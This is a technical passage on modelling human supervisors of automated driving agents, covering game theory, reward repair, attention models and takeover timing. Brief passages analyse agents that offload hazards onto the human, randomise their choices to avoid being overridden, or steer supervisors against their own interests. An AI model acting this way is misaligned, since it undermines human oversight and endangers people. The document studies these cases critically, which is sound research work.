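When the supervisor's type is unknown, Ghosh and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest worst-case avoidable loss. For a supervisor with $p$ of either 0.95 or 0.6, that policy keeps speed in a randomly chosen 15% of hazards. Always braking would forgo a saving of 1.025 per hazard with the good supervisor, and the criterion counts this the same as an equal loss from extra crashes. A builder who minimises the worst-case total loss, rather than the avoidable part, would always brake, and that choice is easier to defend.

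An agent can do better by watching the supervisor. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss of a policy that never adapts can be arbitrarily large, and propose inferring the supervisor's type from the human's actions during use. If the agent starts with even odds between $p = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, each hazard in which the supervisor brakes multiplies the odds on the better supervisor by $0.95/0.6 = 1.58$. Four such hazards in a row raise the odds to 6.3, just enough to justify keeping speed. A hazard in which the supervisor only watches then divides the odds by eight, so the agent goes back to braking. These updates assume that $p$ stays constant, which hidden changes in attention would violate.

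One of their methods, AdaptPool, stores a best response for each of several types and uses the one nearest to the current estimate. If the pool covers only $p = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, an estimate of 0.8 is nearer to 0.95, so the agent would keep its speed and lose 4.4 per hazard instead of 2.5. AdaptPool's guarantee requires closely spaced types. In a small problem, it is safer to solve again for the estimated $p$.

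### Repairing the reward

The original reward charges 2 when the agent brakes and nothing when the supervisor does. If the 2 stands for discomfort in the car and delay behind it, those costs arise whoever presses the pedal. Charging 2 whenever the car brakes gives

$$\ell_{\text{keep}} = 20 - 19.5p + 2p = 20 - 17.5p, \qquad \ell_{\text{brake}} = 2.5$$

The two are equal only at $p = 1$, so braking is best for every $p$ below 1.

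The answer changes so much because the supervisor would brake for most hazards anyway. In 1,000 hazards with $p = 0.95$, an agent that keeps speed leaves the supervisor to brake 950 times. If the agent brakes every time, the car brakes 50 more times, which lowers the total reward by 100, and has 9.75 fewer crashes, which raises it by 975. The original reward penalised all 1,000 brake applications as if they were additional. That would be right only if the penalty were specific to the agent's braking, for instance because it brakes more harshly than a person.

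The braking penalty has to apply once to the car's braking. If the agent and supervisor each incur a penalty of 2 for their own braking, the supervisor's expected penalty, $2p$, is added to the loss of both agent actions, so the switching point stays at 0.897. For the same reason, a penalty of any size on intervention cannot move the switching point when the two act simultaneously. It cannot do so through later steps either, because the agent's choice in this example does not affect how often hazards arise.

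A disagreement charge $\delta$ can also repair the reward. It applies when the supervisor brakes and the agent does not, which adds $p\delta$ to the loss from keeping speed. Braking is then best if

$$\delta > 19.5 - \frac{17.5}{p}$$

The charge must exceed 1.08 at $p = 0.95$ and 1.64 at $p = 0.98$, so a charge set just above the first threshold is too small for the better supervisor. With $\delta = 2$, braking is best for every $p$ below 1, because the resulting reward is the same as charging 2 whenever the car brakes.

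In the video games, Tan and colleagues applied an intervention penalty whenever the two actions differed. In Hazard, this would also penalise the agent for braking while the supervisor does nothing. The threshold at $p = 0.95$ would rise slightly, to 1.14, but a large penalty becomes dangerous when the supervisor is inattentive. At $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 19.4 makes the agent keep speed to match a supervisor who is doing nothing. Setting the penalty to zero when the supervisor's action is "do nothing" avoids this.

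### Changing the order of moves

Now return to the original reward and let the agent see the supervisor's action before choosing its own. Hazard splits into two states, one for each supervisor action. If the supervisor is braking, the agent keeps speed and the expected loss is 0.5. If the supervisor is only watching, the agent brakes and the loss is 2.5. The average is

$$0.5p + 2.5(1-p) = 2.5 - 2p$$

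At $p = 0.95$ this is 0.6, compared with 1.475 under simultaneous moves, and the discounted loss from Clear falls from 1.22 to 0.50. The crash probability is 0.005 in every hazard. The agent's best reply to each supervisor action is the same for every supervisor, so the agent no longer needs $p$ here. In a longer problem, the values of later states would still depend on $\pi_H$.

Under the repaired reward, the car gains nothing from seeing the supervisor's action, because it should brake in every hazard and the loss is 2.5 whichever of them brakes.

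In a real car, the agent can see a supervisor press the pedal as soon as it happens, but it has to wait to learn that they won't. Suppose the wait raises the crash probability under late braking from 0.005 to $q$. Under the original reward, at $p = 0.95$, waiting is still better than keeping speed without waiting as long as $q$ is below 0.18. At $p = 0.6$, the alternative is to brake immediately, and waiting is better only if $q$ is below 0.035. The agent therefore has little time to wait for a poor supervisor compared with a reliable one.

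*Shared Autonomy with IDA* uses this order of moves with no model of the individual pilot, whereas Tan and colleagues' method needs the human's policy during training. IDA's copilot replaces the pilot's action only when its own action has a higher value under an expert policy for every possible goal. The same rule helped eight different people in a landing game. But these values assume that the expert acts from the next step on. This does no harm in Hazard, because the danger is over after one step. On a longer approach to a stopped car, the rule would not intervene while an expert would still have enough room to brake, though the gap may already be too short for a slow supervisor.

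If the supervisor instead sees the agent's choice first, $p$ is replaced by two probabilities, $p_K$ after the agent keeps speed and $p_B$ after it brakes. An intervention charge $\kappa$ can now change the decision. With $p_K = 0.95$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the expected cost is $1.475 + 0.95\kappa$ for keeping speed and $2.5 + 0.05\kappa$ for braking, so the agent brakes if $\kappa$ exceeds 1.14. Without the charge, the decision depends only on $p_K$, which cannot be estimated from the log of a car that braked in every hazard, however many hazards the log records.

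## When the supervisor responds to the agent's policy

The single-agent reduction holds $\pi_H$ fixed while the solver tries different agents. A real supervisor who drives with an agent for a few weeks learns what it does and may stop braking for hazards it usually handles. Suppose an engineer measures $p = 0.95$ in the hazard example with an agent that never brakes, then installs one that brakes in 95% of hazards. If $p$ stayed the same, crashes would fall from 14.75 to 5.5 per 1,000 hazards. If the supervisor comes to rely on the new agent and $p$ drops to 0.1, the 50 hazards the agent misses cause nine crashes and the total is 13.8, so nearly all of the predicted improvement is lost.

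People adapt only partially. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes people who start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and change their actions as they watch it, without copying its policy. Modelling such a supervisor requires specifying how $\pi_H$ depends on $\pi_A$.

### Best response and equilibrium

A Markov game is the two-action model with a separate reward for each party:

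$$(S, A_A, A_H, T, R_A, R_H, \gamma)$$

For $i = A$ or $H$, let $V_i^{\pi_A,\pi_H}(s)$ be the value of the policy pair $(\pi_A,\pi_H)$ to party $i$ in state $s$. It satisfies the same equation as the pair's shared value, with $R_i$ in place of $R$.

The supervisor's policy $\pi_H$ is a best response to $\pi_A$ if no other policy gives the supervisor a higher value in any state. The agent's best response has the same definition with the roles swapped. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other.

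Finding a best response to a fixed Markov policy means solving a single-agent reduction. In an equilibrium, each party's policy solves the reduction obtained by fixing the other's. With finitely many states and actions, at least one equilibrium exists, though it may require random choices. Neither party can gain by changing its equilibrium policy alone, but both might gain by changing together.

### A shared reward does not settle the choice

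For example, the agent and the supervisor might have the same reward and face an obstacle in the lane. Each steers left or right. Both receive a reward of 0 if they choose the same direction and −100 if they choose different directions, because the two inputs then cancel.

| | Supervisor steers left | Supervisor steers right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent steers left | 0 | 100 |
| Agent steers right | 100 | 0 |

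If the supervisor steers left with probability $h$, the agent's expected cost is $100(1-h)$ for steering left and $100h$ for steering right. The agent's best response is to pick the side the supervisor is more likely to pick. Both steering left is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both steering right. In the third equilibrium, each flips a fair coin to choose a side. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the expected cost is 50 whichever way they steer.

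Dimitrakakis and colleagues note that when the agent and supervisor share a reward and a model of the world, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP over joint actions. Here that MDP has two optimal plans. A planner that controlled both parties could pick either one, but this planner cannot choose the supervisor's action. The pair therefore needs a convention, such as always passing on the side with more room, or a signal, such as an arrow on the dashboard that appears before the agent steers. A signal changes the order of moves by letting the supervisor see the agent's choice before acting.

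If the supervisor and the agent each choose a side by an independent coin flip, they mismatch on all $k$ attempts with probability $1/2^k$, or about 6% for four attempts. If both switch sides after each mismatch, they never match. If the supervisor keeps to one side and the agent copies it after a mismatch, they match on the second attempt. The convention therefore has to give the two parties different roles. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a test in which both parties take the same role. Two cars approach an intersection, and the software in each treats its own car as the leader.

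One equilibrium can also be worse than another. If passing on the right carries a penalty of 10 for both parties because of a rough shoulder, both going right is still an equilibrium, since switching alone would carry a penalty of 100.

### When the agent commits first

In a Stackelberg game, one party, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, responds to it. With the agent as leader, the problem is

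$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A^{\pi_A,\,B(\pi_A)}(s_0), \qquad B(\pi_A) \in \arg\max_{\pi_H} V_H^{\pi_A,\pi_H}(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $B(\pi_A)$ is the supervisor's best response. The solver has to work out a new response for every agent policy it considers. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) accordingly warns that Stackelberg games typically involve nested optimisations. The format suits a car whose policy stays fixed between software updates, because the supervisor has months to learn it. It also solves the obstacle problem. If the agent is known always to pass on the left, the supervisor steers left too.

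When the agent and supervisor have different rewards, the agent can shift work to the supervisor by committing to its policy first. In a version of the hazard example, the agent keeps its original reward, while the supervisor's reward depends on crashes and on the effort of braking, which reduces that reward by 1.

| Agent | Supervisor | Agent's loss | Supervisor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps speed | watches | 20 | 20 |
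| keeps speed | brakes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| brakes | watches | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| brakes | brakes | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The supervisor's best response is to brake if the agent keeps speed and to watch if the agent brakes. An agent that commits first therefore loses 0.5 by keeping speed and 2.5 by braking, so it keeps speed and leaves every hazard to the human. The two options become equal if the agent's loss includes a penalty of 2 whenever the car brakes, and adding the supervisor's effort to the agent's loss makes braking better, with a loss of 2.5 against 3.5 for keeping speed.

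#### Supervisors who respond imperfectly

These figures assume a supervisor who never makes a mistake. The quantal response rule relaxes that by making better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda U(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda U(b))}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. With two actions and a utility gap of 2, the person chooses the better action 50% of the time at $\lambda = 0$, 88% at $\lambda = 1$ and almost always at $\lambda = 10$.

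In the hazard game, when the agent keeps speed, the supervisor gains 18.5 more utility by braking than by not braking. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the supervisor therefore brakes 86% of the time. Keeping speed then gives the agent an expected loss of 3.15, so it should commit to braking instead. Above $\lambda \approx 0.12$, keeping speed becomes the better choice. These values of $\lambda$ depend on the utility scale, because doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. An estimate from one experiment therefore can't simply be carried over to a model with different rewards.

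#### Zhao and Zhu's assisted driver

Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*, combine this rule with a game over several steps in which a planner leads and a driver follows. Both can accelerate, brake, change lane, stop or do nothing on a road with three lanes, ten positions and three speeds. They plan five steps ahead, but the driver decides only at the first and fourth steps, to represent people's slower thinking. At the other steps the driver's action is "do nothing".

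The solution works backwards from the last step. For each state $x$ and joint action, it adds the driver's immediate utility $g_H$ to the discounted value of what follows:

$$\tilde g_t(a_A,a_H) = g_H(x,a_A,a_H) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x,a_A,a_H)\,V_{H,t+1}(x')$$

The driver's action probabilities follow from the quantal response rule, with an average over the planner's announced policy:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda \sum_a \pi_A(a \mid x)\,\tilde g_t(a,a_H)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\lambda \sum_a \pi_A(a \mid x)\,\tilde g_t(a,b)\big)}$$

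The planner then picks the $\pi_A$ with the highest value to itself, given the driver's response. The driver responds to the planner's action probabilities, not to the action the planner samples from them, so the two still act simultaneously within the step.

The planner estimates the driver's utility from observed actions. Zhao and Zhu first fit one general utility to five types of simulated driver, then adapt it to each driver with a small amount of that driver's data. The planner also uses the adapted utility as its own, so it and the driver share a reward when the system is in use. With adaptation, all five types reached the destination. In the comparisons shown for a cautious driver, the car got stuck when the driver had no help, and also failed to arrive when the planner used the general utility. When the researchers made two of the drivers choose a different or mistaken action, the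 car still arrived, one step late.

No people took part, and the simulated drivers chose their actions by the same formula that the planner assumed. The results show that the planner can learn about and help drivers of that kind. The setting $\lambda = 10$ also makes these drivers very reliable. Given two actions whose utilities differ by 1, which is the penalty for a turn for the cautious types, they would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 times. The slower pace of human decisions may also be lost when the planner runs. The printed algorithm replans after every step and executes only the first step of each plan, which is one where the driver decides. If the pattern restarts with each plan, the driver decides at every step.

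### When the two disagree about the road

A supervisor who misjudges the danger can respond wrongly even if the response is sensible given their beliefs. Dimitrakakis and colleagues model this with one shared reward function and two transition functions, the agent's $T_A$ and the human's $T_H$. The agent commits to a policy, the human picks the best response under $T_H$, and the agent evaluates the result under $T_A$, which they assume is correct. They assume the human reaches this best response after a period of adaptation, so the human need not plan well at the start.

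In the motorway simulation from the previous section, agents that accounted for the human's mistaken model did considerably better than one that ignored the disagreement. When the human overestimated the accident risk by a factor of 25, an agent that could randomise did best, slightly ahead of the deterministic ones.

A one-step example shows how randomising can help the agent. Suppose the human believes that the fast lane gives 5 less reward than the slow lane, and overriding carries a penalty of 2. If the agent always takes the fast lane, the human always overrides. If the agent takes it 40% of the time, the human expects to lose 2 by not overriding, which equals the penalty, so the human gains nothing by overriding. The agent can then use the fast lane some of the time without being overridden. This only works if the human has to decide before seeing which lane the agent has chosen.

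To find such policies, the algorithm works backwards through the steps. At each state, it solves a linear program for each human action, finding the agent probabilities that maximise the agent's value while keeping that action best from the human's point of view, and then keeps the best solution. The result is only approximately optimal because the agent's planned later actions affect what the human does now. The best plan from a given state can therefore depend on earlier commitments, and the ordinary Bellman equation no longer applies. The general planning problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

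Dimitrakakis and colleagues also bound the reward an agent loses by assuming that the human shares its model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $2d/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $d$ is the largest total difference between the two models' next-state probabilities. The experiments use a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, which makes the bound $800d$. Because the total discounted reward cannot exceed 20, even in an endless drive, the bound is informative only when $d$ is below 0.025.

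Assuming that the agent has the correct model is a serious assumption for supervised driving, because the supervisor is in the car precisely because the agent may be wrong. An agent that plans its driving to avoid overrides will also avoid some that it needed.

### Steering games

When the driver and the controller steer together, they respond to each other within a second. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na et al., 2020) distinguishes three kinds of game that model this interaction. In a Nash game, the driver and the controller each compensate for the other's input at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one leads and the other responds. In a cooperative, or Pareto, game, they minimise a combined cost function.

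In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole simulated all three, along with a "decentralised" case in which each party ignores the other. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The collision-avoidance controller steers left, the driver steers right, and the car adds their steering angles. Each party's cost combines its distance from its own intended path with its steering effort.

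A much smaller game reproduces the pattern. Let the car's sideways position be $y = u_H + u_A$. The driver wants $y = 1$ and the controller wants $y = -1$:

$$J_H = (y-1)^2 + u_H^2, \qquad J_A = (y+1)^2 + u_A^2$$

| Game | Driver's input | Controller's input | Position | Driver's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Nash | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stackelberg, driver leads | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
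| Cooperative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Nash inputs are twice the decentralised ones. If the controller starts at −0.5, the driver's best response is 0.75, the controller's best response to that is −0.875, and the inputs converge to 1 and −1. Na and Cole found the same escalation, with both parties steering harder than in the decentralised case and their inputs cancelling out at equal weights. When the driver leads, the car ends up nearer the controller's path. The driver knows that the controller will counter any steering, so the driver steers less and saves effort. The simulation gave the same result.

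In the decentralised, Nash and cooperative cases with equal weights, the car goes straight ahead, towards the pedestrian. The cooperative solution has the lowest cost of the four and involves no steering. The cost functions represent the two paths around the pedestrian but not the pedestrian, so a compromise between the paths has a low cost. The safety of an equilibrium therefore depends on the rewards used to compute it. In the simulations, a driver who also penalised the accumulated error pulled the car onto their own path, with larger steering angles.

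#### A takeover design from 2025

*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* uses a Nash game to return control to a driver gradually. The driver and the automation follow the same reference path, so there is no dispute about left or right. Each minimises a weighted sum of squared path errors and squared steering torque. The design leaves the torques alone and shifts authority through the weights on path error:

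$$Q_H(t) = \alpha(t)\,Q_H^{\max}, \qquad Q_A(t) = \big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\,Q_A^{\max}$$

As $\alpha$ rises, the automation cares less about the path and so applies less torque. The proposed version makes $\alpha$ depend on how well the driver is doing:

$$\alpha = 1 - \min\big(0.5 + k_1\varepsilon_y + k_2\varepsilon_\psi,\ 1\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_y$ and $\varepsilon_\psi$ are the sizes of the position and heading errors, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants.

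The researchers set the weights $Q_H^{\max}$ using recordings of ten licensed drivers steering along a set path in a simulator, then simulated takeovers at 120 km/h with those weights. In a double lane change, sharing authority equally gave 10.64% less cumulative error than an abrupt switch, and the adaptive rule reduced the error by a further 14.44%. In a single lane change with one participant's weights, the driver's steering input stayed within ±0.9, compared with a range of −2.0 to 1.9 after the abrupt switch.

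The formula caps $\alpha$ at 0.5 during the transition, so even a perfect driver has at most half the authority until it ends, when $\alpha$ jumps to 1. The printed pseudocode also assigns $\alpha$ to the automation, so the automation would withdraw help as the errors grow, the opposite of what the text describes. A larger limitation is that the ten people drove alone. The data give their preferences when no second torque acts on the wheel, and the simulation assumes that they would play a Nash equilibrium once one did. The researchers leave testing people under shared control to future work.

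#### Do drivers steer this way?

Two experiments compare the Nash assumption with measured steering. Na and Cole (2021), in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, recorded six drivers in a simulator while an automated controller intervened. A Nash model fitted to the drivers' steering captured its trend and did better than the classic driver model. The paper also derives a Stackelberg strategy, but compares it with the Nash strategy only in simulation. Na and Cole (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, fitted six drivers individually and found the Nash model significantly better for three and equally good for the other three.

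The results give moderate support to the game model. Half the drivers behaved as if they took the controller's steering into account, but a model without a game would have fit the rest equally well. Predicting how the same drivers steer with a controller they have not used would be a harder test than fitting.

### Choosing between a fixed policy and a game

A fixed $\pi_H$ is enough if the supervisor has no time to learn, as on a single test drive, or if the new agent drives much like the one in the log. It is also enough if the agent's best action is the same for every plausible response by the supervisor. With the repaired reward in the hazard example, braking is best for every $p$ below 1, so the builder does not need to know how $p$ depends on the agent's policy.

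Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to let the supervisor's probabilities depend on the agent's recent record, such as the share of the last 20 hazards in which it braked. If the state includes the outcomes of those hazards, the problem is an ordinary MDP again, and the agent can account for how reliable braking now makes the supervisor less ready later. This approach needs data on how people respond, but it does not assume that they optimise anything. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) also models the driver without a game, as a random process that switches between modes.

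A game model is worth using when the builder must predict responses to agents that nobody has driven with yet, or when the two parties push against each other continuously, as on a shared wheel. The builder then has to choose an equilibrium, and the rewards alone don't determine which one people will reach. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) showed this in three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their input $h$ and on a machine's hidden action $m$. In the first experiment, the machine adjusted $m$ step by step to reduce its own cost, $\tfrac12 m^2 - hm + h^2$, which for a given $h$ is lowest at $m = h$.

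People's actions settled near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader when it adapted fast. The fast machine moved to $m = h$ almost at once, so people could in effect choose both actions. By that logic, a steering controller that reacts in milliseconds may make the driver the leader, while a driving policy that changes twice a year would make the driver the follower. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) examines the same dependence on speed.

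In the second experiment, the machine repeatedly estimated how people responded to it and optimised against the estimate. People adapted too, which benefited them and left the machine worse off. A builder who refits $\pi_H$ after every software update is doing something similar. In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its rule for responding to $h$ and led people to the machine's optimum, which was worse for them even though each person was responding well to the bar. An agent with a badly chosen reward could likewise lead a supervisor to act in ways that increase that reward but leave the supervisor worse off.

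Chasnov and colleagues could test for equilibria because they had set the participants' costs themselves. A driver's costs are unknown, and if the builder estimates them from the same drives used to test for the equilibrium, a flexible enough cost function can make almost any behaviour look like a best response. The builder should estimate the costs from separate data, then change the agent and check whether supervisors' behaviour changes in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount. In the hazard example, a fall in $p$ from 0.95 to 0.85 crosses the switching point, and the builder would need about 70 recorded hazards with each agent for that difference to reach two standard errors.

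Simulated supervisors cannot replace this check. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) points out that many studies test their controllers in simulation on driver models that nobody has validated against natural driving. Simulation can still show what happens when the other party does not respond to the agent. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* includes runs against a car that holds its speed whatever the first car does, which is equivalent to a supervisor who does nothing.

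## What the model assumes about the supervisor and how to test it

The hazard example needed only one fact about the supervisor, the probability of braking. Like any supervisor policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$, this probability depends on assumptions about the supervisor that may be false.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor sees the modelled state and nothing more | Logged drives give the wrong effects for actions | Add the missing variable, or let the agent see the supervisor's action |
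| The supervisor has no relevant memory | Missed hazards come in runs that the model does not predict | Add attention or recent history to the state |
| The supervisor behaves the same over time | The probabilities go out of date | Recalibrate, refit, or let the parameters drift |
| The supervisor reacts within one step | The modelled supervisor brakes too early | Add elapsed time or pending commands to the state |
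| The supervisor acts competently | Every takeover counts as a rescue | Model the quality of control after a takeover |
| The supervisor wants what the reward says | A planned turn counts as a complaint about the agent | Add the supervisor's goal to the state |

If a builder estimates $\pi_H$ from logged drives, it already reflects the behaviour of clumsy and unwilling supervisors, so the policy itself doesn't assume that the supervisor is competent or shares the agent's goals. Those two assumptions matter when the builder derives $\pi_H$ from a reward, or when the transition function treats every takeover as a success. The other four assumptions affect any policy of this form.

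### What the supervisor can see

A supervisor may notice a danger that the sensors miss, such as a child behind a parked van. In a hypothetical example, such a danger is present 10% of the time in one of the model's states, and the supervisor brakes exactly when the danger is present. The car then crashes 10% of the time if it brakes and would crash 80% of the time if it did not. It never crashes when the danger is absent.

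In the log, 10% of the steps with braking lead to a crash and none of the others do, so an agent that plans with a transition function fitted to this log will avoid braking. Yet in a car with no supervisor, braking every time would cut the crash rate in this state from 8% to 1%. The log is misleading because the hidden danger affects both the supervisor's action and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

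In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) simulate a physician who chooses treatments using two facts about each patient that the agent cannot observe. Even with the correct transition and reward functions, the agent's best policy does no better than random treatment, and the physician does worse. An agent that sees the physician's intended treatment before choosing does better than all three, because even a poor decision carries information about the hidden facts.

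Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy with access to the human's intended action is never worse than the best policy without it. They also prove that this access doesn't improve the best policy if the human's decision depends only on variables the agent observes. They add the intended action to the state, which gives the same enlarged state $(s, a_H)$ that Tan and colleagues use. This state gives an MDP if each hidden factor affects only the current decision, reward and next state. A van that blocks the view for five seconds breaks that condition, and the agent then also needs the supervisor's earlier actions.

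A supervisor who sees less than the modelled state is less of a problem, because $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$ can average over what they happen to notice. However, a supervisor who has not noticed a stopped car in one step of a tenth of a second has probably not noticed it in the next, so the misses are correlated across steps, which violates the assumption of no memory.

### Attention and memory

In the hazard example, suppose an attentive supervisor brakes with probability 0.95 and an inattentive one with probability 0.6. Between one hazard and the next, an attentive supervisor stays attentive with probability 0.9, and an inattentive one becomes attentive with probability 0.3. Over a long drive, the supervisor is attentive for 75% of hazards and brakes in 86% of them. A model that applies this average to each hazard independently gives a 1.9% probability that the supervisor will miss two given consecutive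 hazards. The correct figure is 3.3%, because inattention tends to last.

Attention also depends on what the car is doing. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* models a driver who relies on a mental estimate of the road while looking at a screen. The estimate becomes less certain the longer the glance lasts, and the driver looks up when checking the road is worth more than continuing the task. With lane-centring switched on, the modelled driver tolerates more uncertainty and looks away for longer. The model captured how glances changed with lane assistance and speed in recordings of real driving. A builder should therefore not apply glance data from manual driving to a supervised car. The time since the driver last looked at the road is also a good candidate for a state variable.

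*Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs* (Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues) measured the effect of distraction in an online game with 39 people. Players had four seconds to identify objects for a simulated automated car, and for part of the game they also had to solve arithmetic problems. The arithmetic reduced the share of correct answers by 7% and slowed answers by an average of 364 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 74.7 mph covers 12 metres. The result supports including attention in the model, but it does not provide a braking delay because the players pressed keys and did not control the car.

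#### A model with hidden attention

The agent cannot observe attention directly, so the model must be a POMDP, which adds two parts to an MDP:

$$(S, A_A, T, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o \mid s', a_A)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a_A$ leads to state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden variables, and revises it after every observation.

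Let $x$ be the car and traffic, which the agent observes, and $z$ the supervisor's attention, which it does not. If attention affects the car only through the supervisor's actions and changes with probability $Z(z' \mid z)$, the belief $b$ changes as follows once the agent has seen $a_H$:

$$b'(z') = \frac{\sum_z Z(z' \mid z)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid x, z)\,b(z)}{\sum_z \pi_H(a_H \mid x, z)\,b(z)}$$

For the hazard example, write $b$ for the probability that the supervisor is attentive. The probability of braking is then

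$$p = 0.95\,b + 0.6\,(1-b) = 0.6 + 0.35\,b$$

Under the original reward, keeping speed is better than braking only if $p$ exceeds 0.897, so the agent should keep speed only if $b$ exceeds 0.85. At $b = 0.90$ it keeps speed, with an expected loss of 2.16. If the supervisor then fails to brake, the belief about their attention during that hazard becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.10} = 0.53$$

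With that belief, keeping speed has an expected loss of 4.7, compared with 2.5 for braking. The supervisor may become attentive again by the next hazard, and this possibility raises the belief to 0.62, which is still far too low for the agent to keep speed.

However many hazards in a row the supervisor brakes for, the agent's belief that the supervisor is attentive settles at 0.83 at the start of the next one, because attention may have lapsed since the last. The agent should therefore go back to braking, unless it has other evidence of attention.

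A camera could supply evidence of the supervisor's attention. If it reports "eyes on the road" 90% of the time for an attentive supervisor and 30% of the time for an inattentive one, that report triples the odds of attention. The belief rises from 0.83 to 0.94, and the agent can maintain its speed. The opposite report would lower the belief from 0.83 to 0.41. Reports made within the same second are correlated, however, because a person can stare ahead while thinking about something else. A model that treated ten such "eyes on the road" reports as independent would wrongly multiply the odds by 59,049.

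#### Planning with beliefs

In this example, a threshold on $b$ is the complete solution because the agent's choice affects neither attention nor later hazards. If the agent can ask the supervisor to look up, it must also plan for how its actions will change the belief. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) models such requests. Its state combines the physical system with the operator's cognitive state $h$, and a request $e$ changes $h$ with probability $T_C(h' \mid h, e)$. The operator can take control only in certain cognitive states, and the model penalises each request for the human effort it requires.

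Fu and Topcu assume that the cognitive state is known and that, given the request, it changes independently of the physical system. In a car, hard braking or a horn can also make someone look up, so $T_C$ should depend on the traffic too. In the hazard example, an agent loses 2.5 per hazard by braking and 1.475 by relying on a supervisor who is certainly attentive. If the agent would otherwise brake, a request that serves a single hazard can therefore reduce its loss by at most 1.025.

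Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, show how to plan when the hidden variable is the human's current goal. They prove that in their model the observed state, the record of completed subtasks and the belief about that goal together satisfy the Markov property, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with beliefs in its state. Because beliefs take continuous values, the agent learns an approximate policy by deep reinforcement learning.

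Their agent also does not see the human's actions, only the results. It averages over the actions that could have produced them. In a car, if attention stays the same during the step, the corresponding update is

$$b'(z) \propto b(z)\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H \mid x,z)\,T(x' \mid x,a_A,a_H)$$

where $\propto$ means that the values must still be scaled to sum to one. Lin and colleagues use separate transition functions for the human and the agent, which suits two bodies moving independently. An agent and supervisor who control the same car need the joint function shown here.

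Jansen (2021), in *Shared control lane-keeping assistance with a potentially distracted human in the loop*, infers distraction from steering and the car's position, without a camera. In simulation, the assistant significantly improved lane-keeping. But planning took too long for practical use, and all the drivers were simple hand-written models. The method also relies on the driver steering continuously. The supervisor of a hands-free system normally does not steer, so a lack of steering is weak evidence of distraction.

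### Behaviour that changes over time

Lam (2017), in *Improving Sequential Decision Making in Human-In-The-Loop Systems*, warns that a model of a person may become inaccurate as outside factors change their behaviour. A supervisor may tire during a long drive, or start to rely on the agent after weeks of using it. The car's messages can also change the supervisor's behaviour. Feng gives the example of a driver who looks at a blocked lane because the car has just asked about it. This look is the same as a spontaneous one, but it is weaker evidence that the driver understands the scene.

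According to Feng, recalibration is enough if the model still ranks situations correctly but all its probabilities are too high. For instance, if it predicts takeovers twice as often as they occur at every level of risk, the builder can halve its predicted probabilities. Feng recommends refitting the model, a larger repair, if the inputs contain the relevant information but their effects have changed.

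To track gradual change in $p$, the builder can give recent hazards more weight. If each hazard is weighted at 0.95 times the next more recent one, a long record is only as informative as 39 equally weighted hazards. That is too few for the hazard example, where about 70 were needed to distinguish an estimate of 0.95 for $p$ from the switching point. A weight of 0.98 raises the equivalent number to 99, but the estimate then responds more slowly to change. When hazards are rare, no weight gives an estimate that is both current and precise, so the agent should use a cautious value of $p$.

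### Reaction time

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers from conditional automation. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request to take over and the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In one collection of 520 cases, the mean takeover time in each study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Results from real cars can also differ substantially from simulator results.

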